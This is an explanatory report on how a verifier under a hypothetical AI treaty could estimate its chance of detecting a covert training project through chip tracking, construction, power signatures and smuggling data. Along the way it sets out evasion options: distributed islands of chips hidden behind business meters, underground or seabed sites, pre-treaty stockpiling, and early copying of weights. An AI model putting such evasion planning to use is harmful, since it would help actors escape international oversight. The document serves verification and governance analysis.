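# Estimating whether a covert AI compute project would be detected before it finishes training

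## What a covert compute project is and what counts as detecting it

A covert compute project trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model on computing hardware that its owner hides from those entitled to know about it. The owner, or evader, may be a state, a company or a smaller group. The verifier is the state or international body that looks for such projects. Anyone who wants to limit AI training by agreement needs to estimate how likely the verifier is to find a covert project, and how soon, because few governments will limit their own training if a rival can continue in secret.

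### Training runs and the chips they need

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist of many numbers, called weights, that determine the output for a given input. A training run sets these weights. The developer's chips process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, apply the changes and start on the next batch. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains that in conventional training, all the chips work from a single version of the model and must exchange updates after every batch. Developers therefore put them in one building to minimize transfer time. Newer methods let separate groups of chips, called islands, train their own copies of the model and exchange updates only occasionally, but these methods require some extra computation.

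Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

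Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip. This allows chips of different generations to be added together. For example, a server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips is about 18 H100e. Parshall rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second and assumes that a training run uses 40% of them. At that rate, one chip would need about 1,500 years to repeat the Llama run, and 10,000 chips would need about eight weeks. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take roughly 20,000 H100s running continuously for two years, and the site would draw as much electricity as 26,000 American homes.

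### Why a limit on training depends on finding undeclared chips

Tens of thousands of chips are harder to move unnoticed than data and code, which an evader can copy onto a disk and carry across a border. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing power ("compute") is the easiest of the inputs to AI to place under controls that other states can check. A brief from the Scientific Advisory Board of the United Nations (2025) adds that developers cannot do without compute and will probably rely on it more in the future.

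Declared compute is hardware whose existence and use the owner has reported to the verifier. All other compute is undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier two tasks, which arms controllers call correctness and completeness. Correctness means checking that declared chips did what their owners reported. Completeness means establishing that nobody is running large amounts of undeclared work, whether in the idle hours of a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on a large, scattered collection of chips.

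A rational evader picks the route the verifier watches least well, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance on that route, as Baker and colleagues point out. Flawless monitoring of declared data centres would then achieve little against an evader with a hidden one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on misuse of monitored chips than on the search for hidden ones. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and if inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

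As of late 2026, no treaty limits AI training, although researchers have drafted several. In September, the United States and China agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announced topics were shared testing methods and a channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

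The drafts differ widely in what they would forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100e. Other drafts put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. A lower ceiling means that a verifier has to be able to find smaller projects. Two existing laws, the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵) and California's SB 53 (10²⁶), also use FLOP thresholds, but they impose duties such as safety testing and incident reporting on developers of large models and do not cap the size of a run.

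### Five stages and their traces

A covert project has five stages: chip acquisition, construction of a facility to house the chips, power supply, operation, and use of the finished model. Each stage gives outsiders a different chance to notice the project.

Customs records can reveal chip acquisition. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a sudden surge in imports of advanced chips to a region whose declared facilities do not need them. During construction, the most revealing feature is often the cooling plant, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the main outward difference between a data centre and other buildings. Once the data centre is running, its power demand hardly falls at night, whereas a typical business closes and averages only about half of its peak demand. Training also makes power demand rise and fall in a regular pattern, because it repeats the same cycle of calculation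 and data exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when the operator mixes training with declared work of another kind. Baker and colleagues mention large disinformation operations and cyberattacks as ways to deploy a model that would not appear among public AI products. If such activity went beyond what any declared model could do, a hidden model would be one explanation.

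Verifiers gather some of these traces by national technical means, a state's own methods of remote collection, such as satellites and intercepted communications. These methods need nobody's permission. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for everything a state can do without the suspect's consent, including rewarding whistleblowers and studying customs and bank records. The narrower sense is more useful for an estimate because it separates sources that fail for different reasons. For example, building underground hides a project from satellites, but an electrician who worked on it could still report it.

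The stages overlap. Chips arrive during construction, and the first hall can begin training before the second is finished. Some projects also skip a stage. An evader who places small islands of chips inside existing factories and offices, behind the electricity meter of a business large enough to mask the extra load, builds nothing that a satellite could pick out. However, Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on islands of 16 chips would need about 130 such hosts, and each host adds people who know about the project. Chip acquisition may be over before the verifier starts work, if the evader set chips aside in the year before an agreement took effect.

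Design choices also shift the risk of detection from one stage to another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes data centres on the seabed as hard to find once in place but hard to build in secret. Data centres in mines or excavated cavities may be easier to notice once running, but their construction is easier to hide because an evader can pass off the digging as civil or mining work. A single figure for the chance of detection during construction is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst specifies the kind of project.

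### Four results that people call detection

Detection happens when the verifier obtains evidence strong enough to act on. This definition doesn't specify what the evidence must show, and writers use "detection" for at least four different results.

The weakest kind of detection is a suspicion, based on evidence that fits both a covert project and an innocent explanation. Parshall looked at 796 buildings with measured loads averaging above 50 kilowatts and found six whose demand stayed nearly flat month after month. A verifier could reasonably send an inspector to all six. Until the inspector has been inside, though, the flat demand is only a reason to look, because cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and businesses with a lot of refrigeration also draw power around the clock.

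A verifier learns that chips are missing by comparing the number that factories made with the number that owners declared and finding a gap too large to be explained by error. Analysts can do this without having seen any site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments, press investigations and other evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. That is strong evidence of large-scale diversion, but it doesn't give inspectors a location to visit.

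A verifier knows the location of a covert project when it can name a site and show that undeclared chips are there. It may still not know what the chips are for. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one island of chips might be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run, since a rack of 16 chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

Producing proof that other states will accept is harder still, because their governments did not collect the evidence and may prefer not to believe it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the test-ban negotiations of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not from seismologists. Daley expects the same dispute over any limit on compute. Drafters can somewhat reduce what must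 be proved if they make refusal to admit inspectors a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that the verifier need not prove what happened inside a site that a state has closed to inspection.

These results can arrive out of order. A defector may hand over an address before anyone has noticed a gap in the books.

Analysts with the same evidence can correctly report different chances of detection if they define detection differently. Suppose a verifier cannot account for a million H100e and nobody knows of a site. That amount is realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of AI chips that public sources cannot account for on the order of a million. If detection means knowing that chips are missing, the chance is already 100%. If it means knowing where the project is, the chance depends on a search that has barely begun. For illustration, say the verifier estimates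 a 30% chance of finding the main site within a year and, if it does, a 60% chance of convincing other governments. If detection means proof that other governments accept, the chance is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%.

Real data show the same gap between counting chips and finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres gave locations for only 15%. The catalogue included only big, publicly visible sites, so a determined intelligence service would locate more of the chips. The gap still matters because, at Parshall's rates, a million H100s working together would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 days.

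Published estimates can depend on how detection is defined. The analysis behind AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China, estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". American analysts might well become suspicious long before they had such evidence, so the range is not an estimate of how much China could divert unnoticed.

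Suspicion alone never counts as detection. Whether a stronger finding counts depends on the action it is meant to support. A count of missing chips is enough to demand a diplomatic explanation, while joint sanctions need proof that convinces the other states. For stopping a training run, the working standard is that the verifier knows where the chips are, because it cannot inspect or switch off chips it has not found.

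### What the probability means

Once the analyst has settled on a result, they still need to work out how the chances of detection at the separate stages combine into a cumulative probability, the chance that the verifier has detected the project by a given date. The chances can't simply be added, since five stages at 30% each would come to 150%. The analyst also needs to know whether the cumulative probability is high before the run ends. Daley observes that a regime which catches a prohibited run only after the evader has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A 90% chance of detection within five years is little help against a run that takes eight weeks.

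Both questions assume that a project exists. An 80% chance of detection means that the verifier would find about eight out of ten covert projects of the kind described. The verifier must judge separately, from motives and means, how likely such a project is to exist. Both estimates are needed to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose the verifier initially put the chance of a covert project at 50%, then ran a search with an 80% chance of finding it. After finding nothing, the verifier should still put the chance at one in six (0.5 × 0.2, divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5). If the initial estimate had been 10%, it would fall to about 2% after the same result.

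The chance of detection does affect how many projects there are, through deterrence. By a standard result that Parshall takes from the theory of inspections, a rational evader goes ahead only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the evader values the finished model at nine times the penalty for being caught, only a detection chance of 90% or more will deter it. Evaders who go ahead despite a capable verifier will therefore tend to be those who want the model very much or have good reason to trust their concealment, so an estimate based on the average evader will overstate the chance of catching them.

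## Setting out the project: its size, its schedule and the deadline for finding it

A chance of detection means little until the analyst has described the project the verifier has to find. The description needs to give the project's size in FLOP, the number and location of its chips, its schedule, and the date after which finding it no longer helps. These depend on each other. For example, an evader who uses fewer chips has to train for longer to reach the same FLOP.

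### Chips, utilisation and time

The size of a training run is

C = N × R × u × t

where N is the number of chips, R is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, u is the utilisation (the share of that peak that goes into training) and t is the length of the run in seconds.

At Parshall's peak rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, each chip performs 5.06 × 10²² FLOP in 740 days (6.39 × 10⁷ seconds). Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in that time therefore takes about 19,800 chips, which rounds to the figure of 20,000 H100s.

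Parshall assumes 40% utilisation, measured against the chip's rate for 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes the more precise 16-bit numbers at half that rate, 989 trillion operations a second, so the assumption amounts to 80% of the 16-bit rate. The evader would therefore have to train mostly in 8-bit arithmetic and do it efficiently. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the same run would need about 39,500 chips.

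Meta's experience suggests that 20,000 chips is near the low end. Rahman cites 54 days in which Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. Even if the entire run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP had fitted into those 54 days, each chip would have averaged about 500 trillion operations a second, compared with the 792 trillion Parshall assumes. At Meta's rate, 10²⁷ FLOP in 740 days would take about 31,000 chips. Parshall's calculation also leaves out downtime. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in the 54 days, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would have about ten failures a day. Still, the low figure is reasonable for a verifier to plan around, since a smaller project is generally harder to find.

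### Three reference projects

Covert projects could differ widely in size and layout, so this section uses three reference projects that cover most of the range. A developer with nothing to hide would put its chips in a few large data centres, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a ban on large training runs to push evaders towards spreading the work over smaller sets of chips. A government might hide far more chips than any company could.

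The first is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on about 130 islands of 16 chips each. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected that about 30 models would pass that threshold by the start of 2027.

The size of the islands comes from the registration limit of 16 H100e in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit left a gap because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as slightly less than 16 H100e, but they hold 4,000 gigabytes (GB), while 16 H100s hold 1,280 GB. More memory lets each island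 hold a larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) closed the gap with a second limit, under which owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many islands.

The figure of 130 islands is close to the evader's best case. Parshall gets 131 by assuming a connection of one gigabit a second and as much memory as the model needs, even if the evader has to solder extra memory onto the boards. If splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency, the number would be 124. An evader who kept to the 1,280 GB limit would need 298. Rahman, who built the simulator that Parshall adapted, assumes a connection a tenth as fast and gets 4,706 islands for a run of the same size. Nobody has tested any of these figures at scale.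 The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth as much. The resulting model may also be worse than the FLOP used to train it suggests. Because it is short of memory, Rahman's simulated evader trains a small model on far more data than is efficient, and the model is only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

The second reference project is the single site with 20,000 H100s from the calculation above.

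The third is a state project with about 500,000 H100e, a rough guess at how much a government could keep out of a registry. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips untracked, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten consider about a million unaccounted for.

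| | Islands | Single site | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 2,100 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | 740 days | 73 days | 3 days |
| Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | about 20 years | 2 years | 29 days |
| Largest run in 740 days | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The times are based on Parshall's output per chip. For the state project, they also depend on the assumption that all the chips can work on one run without loss. At Parshall's figure of about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the three projects would draw roughly 3, 32 and 800 megawatts.

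These sizes will become outdated because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect drafters to lower their thresholds for this reason. If algorithms improved by 50% a year, an evader could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run after two years with about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they improved threefold each year, as they have recently, the evader would need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

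### The longest run worth starting

The 740 days in these calculations come from an argument in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) about when a long run stops making sense. The paper considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must decide when to start training. Waiting leaves less time to train but gives access to better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget.

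Suppose these improvements together raise the useful output of a run by a factor of e^g each year, and call the fixed date F. A run of length T starts at F − T, so the total useful training is proportional to

e^(g(F − T)) × T.

This is largest where its derivative with respect to T is zero, which happens when 1 − gT = 0. The best length is therefore T = 1/g. If a run would take longer than that, the developer does better to wait, because the faster progress later more than makes up for the lost time. The growth rate g is the sum of three terms, for hardware price-performance (gH), algorithms (gS) and spending (gI):

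T = 1 / (gH + gS + gI)

The terms are continuous growth rates, so an improvement of 50% a year enters as ln 1.5, or 0.405. For a strict regime like MIRI's, Rahman assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and spending by 3%. The sum is 0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030 = 0.493, and T is 2.03 years, or 740 days. (Adding up the percentages directly would give 0.59 and a limit of about 620 days, which is an easy mistake to make.)

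Without a treaty, progress is much faster, so the limit is much shorter. Rahman puts current growth at 1.37 times a year for hardware, 3 times for algorithms and 3.5 times for spending, which gives a limit of about 4.5 months. Epoch AI argues that developers can add newly bought chips during a run, so it leaves out spending and gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

An evader under a strict treaty may be unable to buy anything new. If it hid a fixed stock of chips before the agreement began, waiting would bring neither better hardware nor a larger cluster, and only the algorithm term would remain. The limit is then 1/ln 1.5, or about two and a half years. The choice of terms has a large effect on the number of chips that the verifier should be looking for:

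| Growth rates | Terms included | Longest run | H100s for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict regime | algorithms only | 900 days | 16,000 |
| Strict regime | all three | 740 days | 20,000 |
| Today's | algorithms only | 11 months | 44,000 |
| Today's | hardware and algorithms | 8.6 months | 56,000 |
| Today's | all three | 4.5 months | 107,000 |

A training run could last even longer than two and a half years, because MIRI's draft would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Rahman's figure of 50% a year is based on expecting such restrictions to work only partly. If they worked completely, the algorithm term would fall to zero, and algorithmic progress would no longer give an evader with a fixed stock of chips a reason to limit the length of its run.

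Other considerations favour shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues point out that hardware breaks, bugs force developers to throw away work, and uncertainty about future progress makes it unwise to commit to one long run. Rahman notes that a long run also gives whistleblower programmes and inspections more time to expose it, although a shorter run of the same size needs more chips, more money and usually more sites. Two years is therefore a reasonable planning assumption under a strict treaty, but estimates should also consider a six-month run, which would need about 80,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

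### The schedule and its critical path

Training is only the last part of the schedule. The earlier tasks overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate how long the project takes. Project managers instead draw a network of tasks that shows which ones have to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and it determines when the project ends. Any other task has slack, meaning it can slip somewhat without delaying the end.

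Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, applied this method to a hypothetical country that secretly builds a small batch of uranium bombs. Their network has about 200 tasks and 600 links between them. Some linked tasks can overlap. For example, engineers can start designing the enrichment cascade, the chain of machines that concentrates the uranium, eight weeks after they start designing the machines. The project takes 338 weeks on a budget of $190 million, or 260 weeks if the country doubles all its resources.

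Because of the overlaps, shortcuts can save less time than they seem to. In the 260-week version that *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) analysed further, the country needs another 68 weeks once it has enough enriched uranium. A country that started with stolen uranium would still need 208 weeks, because those 68 weeks can begin only after about 140 weeks of other preparation, which normally goes on alongside enrichment.

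An evader with a warehouse full of chips is in a similar position, because it still needs somewhere to run them. The following schedule for the 20,000-chip site shows how the tasks fit together. All the durations are invented except the training time.

| Task | Start (month) | End (month) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and design the site | 0 | 3 | none |
| Build the site | 3 | 18 | none |
| Acquire the chips | 0 | 15 | 3 months |
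| Arrange the power supply | 6 | 16 | 2 months |
| Install and test the chips | 18 | 20 | none |
| Train the model | 20 | 44 | none |

The tasks add up to 69 months of work, but some overlap, so the project takes 44 months. If the evader already had the chips, it would still finish in month 44, because construction determines the finish date. A stockpile would lower the chance of detection, however, by removing the 15 months in which a supplier or customs officer might notice the purchases.

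Slack also affects how much the verifier can delay the project by disrupting it. If a seizure set back the chip deliveries by two months, training would still start on time, but a five-month setback would delay it by two months. Brown and colleagues give an example in which disrupting any task on the critical path delays the project by two weeks, while disrupting a longer task off the path delays it by four, because that disruption exceeds the task's slack.

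The chance of detection depends less on the number of stages than on the number of months during which the project leaves traces. An analyst could add a stage by splitting construction into earthworks and fitting-out, but the verifier would have no more to see. More time means more satellite passes, more deliveries and more employees who might talk.

Suppose the verifier has a 2% chance of detecting the project in each month that it remains undetected. This monthly chance is called the hazard rate. Over 44 months, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.98⁴⁴, or 59%. If the evader used 80,000 chips, trained for six months and needed no extra time to build, the project would last 26 months and the chance would fall to 41%. Both versions go through the same stages, but a site four times as large would probably be more conspicuous. The faster project would be riskier for the evader if its hazard rate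 were above about 3.4% a month.

### The finish line and the deadline

The verifier also has to decide which event it is trying to prevent. The latest deadline it could choose is the first use of the model, which may come months after the main training run. Developers normally follow that run with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts the model to particular tasks. But an evader doesn't need the large site for fine-tuning. MIRI's draft bans fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, and at Parshall's rates a single island of 16 H100s could do that much in three months. A verifier that aimed only to act before first use might therefore find the large site empty and have to search for one rack of chips.

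The evader could also copy the weights elsewhere before training ends. Developers regularly save a model's state during training in case hardware fails. A model with 405 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1-405B, takes up about 810 GB at two bytes per weight and fits on a portable drive. A partly trained model is usually worse than a smaller one fully trained with the same compute, but it may already exceed the legal limit. The site with 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week and 10²⁶ in 73 days. Under a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, a strict verifier would have to set the deadline for detection about a week after training begins.

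The end of the main training run is a sensible default deadline, because until then the verifier can still keep the evader from getting the full model by seizing the chips. If a partially trained model would already be dangerous, the date the run passes the banned size is a better deadline. An estimate should state which deadline it uses, because the two can be almost two years apart for the 20,000-chip site.

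Detecting the project just as training finishes would be too late, because the verifier needs time to respond. It may have to persuade allies, demand access and, if the evader refuses, decide on sanctions or force. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how to respond to a violation. In the nuclear case, Brown and colleagues expect diplomacy to take months or years and look for ways to slow the project in the meantime. In their model, two well-chosen disruptions, such as embargoes on key equipment, lengthen the project from 260 weeks to 348, even when the country knows which tasks are likely to be disrupted and rearranges its plans. This option is largely gone once an AI project has begun training, because the evader already has its chips and an embargo can only cut off replacements.

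The deadline for detection is the finish line minus the response time. If the finish line is the end of training and a response takes six months, the deadline for the 20,000-chip site is month 38, about 18 months into the run, so evidence from construction and most of the training period can arrive in time. For the 130 islands, the deadline would be month 24 if the evader needed six months to set them up and then trained for two years.

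The state project leaves much less room for detection. Suppose the government takes 30 months to prepare the site or sites, then completes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. Training ends in month 31, and the detection deadline is month 25, five months before the run begins. Evidence of the training itself, however clear, would come too late for the verifier to stop it.

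## Estimating the chance of detection while chips are acquired

A verifier has the most time to respond if it notices a covert project while the evader is still collecting chips. The evidence at this stage is also unusually good for a secret activity, because few companies make AI chips and analysts already estimate where most of the chips go. However, the verifier can usually tell from this evidence how much computing power is missing, but not where it is.

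### From the factory to the owner

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on a handful of companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does most of the packaging that joins processor and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking every new chip is therefore feasible, and that if tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing a few plants.

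Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers and distributors, which sell on to the companies that run the chips. No public register lists the final owners, so Epoch AI infers them from financial data. It first estimates how many chips each vendor sold, using revenue and average prices, and then divides them among owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI checks some of these shares against the companies' capital spending and adjusts them. It assigns all of Google's own chips, called TPUs, to Google. Most of the rest goes into an "Other" category, which covers dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and unidentified buyers.

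Under an agreement, a verifier would have better information, such as manufacturers' sales records, owners' declarations and inspectors' counts. The calculation would be the same:

missing chips = chips produced − chips accounted for

### What the subtraction shows

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold by the end of 2025 to a named company, which leaves about 4.5 million. It attributes 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten reach their figure of about a million by assuming that further work could trace much of this remainder. That assumption is a judgement, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

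The unit also needs correcting, because Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips but the underlying figures are in H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million. The number of physical chips can be very different from the number of H100e. According to Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If Google declared 800,000 chips and the verifier subtracted them from 2 million H100e produced, 1.2 million would seem to be missing. A million missing H100e could be 400,000 of these TPUs or about 3.2 million of Nvidia's older A100s.

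A cluster built from chips with no known owner can't contain more chips than are missing, so a million H100e is a rough ceiling on its size. That is twice the size of the state project and 50 times the size of the single site, so the subtraction doesn't rule out any of the three reference projects. The largest such cluster is probably much smaller, since the missing chips likely have many owners, most of whom have no reason to hide.

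The ceiling excludes chips whose owner is known. Tracing a chip to a company doesn't show what the company did with it, and a government could build a hidden cluster with that company's help. For a Chinese state project, the verifier also has to consider the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to China.

Small errors in the large figures can change the remainder substantially. "Other" is mostly Nvidia chips and makes up about a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, which implies an Nvidia total of roughly 13 million H100e. If Epoch AI is wrong about the largest customers' share by five percentage points, the remainder changes by about 670,000 H100e. Some errors cancel out, though. Epoch AI estimates TPUs at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, but it assigns them all to Google, so an error there changes the chips produced and the chips accounted for by the same amount.

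The delay between a chip's sale and its use can also produce a shortfall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only 16 million of about 20 million H100e sold were operating at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month delay. An inspector who counted only running chips would find about 4 million missing even if nobody had hidden any.

These totals are also going out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* shows that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. A verifier that still couldn't account for 5% of it would then be missing 2.5 million H100e.

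Subtraction is more informative for a single company or trade route, where a gap gives investigators somewhere to start. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

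### What smuggling reveals about detection

The best real data on secret chip purchases come from American export controls, which have barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. The estimate is a weighted average of two calculations.

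One calculation counts chips that left legal supply chains. Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, adding up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the total: the chips missing at Megaspeed, and $2.5 billion of servers that American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting. Epoch AI discounted the cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divided the discounted total by the share of smuggling that it assumes becomes public, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

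The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumed, based on newspaper investigations, that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer, it reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

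Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling is discovered, which is the figure a verifier would most like to know. It used a median of 25%, based on analogies with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The documented total is over 40% of the median estimate of total smuggling, but this isn't a measured detection rate, because it counts every allegation in full and the estimate depends partly on the assumed 25%.

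The dealer calculation doesn't use the assumed detection share of 25%, so it can serve as a rough check on it. If 25% of chips are detected, a median of 530,000 H100e implies that Epoch AI treats about 130,000 H100e of the documented cases as real deliveries. That is 19% of the dealer median, and between 6% and 57% across the dealer range. The assumed 25% is therefore plausible, but the evidence is too weak to narrow the range much.

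Earlier estimates add less support than they seem to. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI based much of its dealer calculation on CNAS's method, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three estimates.

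The share of chips that are discovered differs from the chance of noticing a particular buyer, because two very large cases dominate the documented total and small purchases leave far less evidence. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips over about six months, and it identified 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It considers these figures almost certainly an underestimate.

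Detection also tends to come late. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro case in 2026, after many of the servers had already reached China. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deliveries, which raises the share eventually detected but doesn't recover the chips. A government may know before the public. For example, the US Commerce Department had blocked shipments to one of the intermediaries long before the indictment.

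A treaty could make covert chip purchases easier to detect than they are under export controls, which don't require anyone to track a chip after its sale. Within China, reselling banned chips isn't illegal. But a government would probably hide its purchases more carefully than the smugglers in a report by CNAS (2025), who relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

### Chips set aside before an agreement

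AI Futures Project's range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute refers to chips that China has set aside by the time an agreement takes effect. The range is quoted as an 80% confidence interval in the discussion under a follow-up post by the group. It assumes that China starts setting chips aside a year in advance and that both governments act competently.

The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, which a member of the project describes as "before accounting for detection". This can't refer to the stock at the end of 2025, because even the top of the range, 1.4% of 20.2 million, is only about 280,000. The world's stock would have to be at least 107 million H100e for 1.5 million to fall within the range, and about 200 million for it to fall near the middle. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets the agreement in 2029, when the stock could well be that large.

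An analyst can turn the 80% interval into a rough chance of detection, because it leaves a 10% chance on each side. The United States would have about a 10% chance of getting unambiguous evidence if China diverted 0.1% of the stock, and about a 90% chance if it diverted 1.4%. Astral Codex Ten reported a claim that investigators could trace 98.5% of chips. That would leave 1.5% untraced, slightly above the top of the range, so the figure is cautious from the verifier's point of view.

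These numbers are expert judgement. AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

Advance warning of a restriction can let buyers stockpile before it takes effect. For example, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the rules took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to build up a year's supply. A treaty would probably take longer than that to negotiate, and everyone would know about the talks.

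### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart, researchers at MIRI, recommend relying mainly on tracking chips rather than finding secret data centres. They expect hidden data centres to be hard to detect, and a distributed run would not need a large one. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would restrict, since a building matters only if it contains them. Their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart would still look for data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

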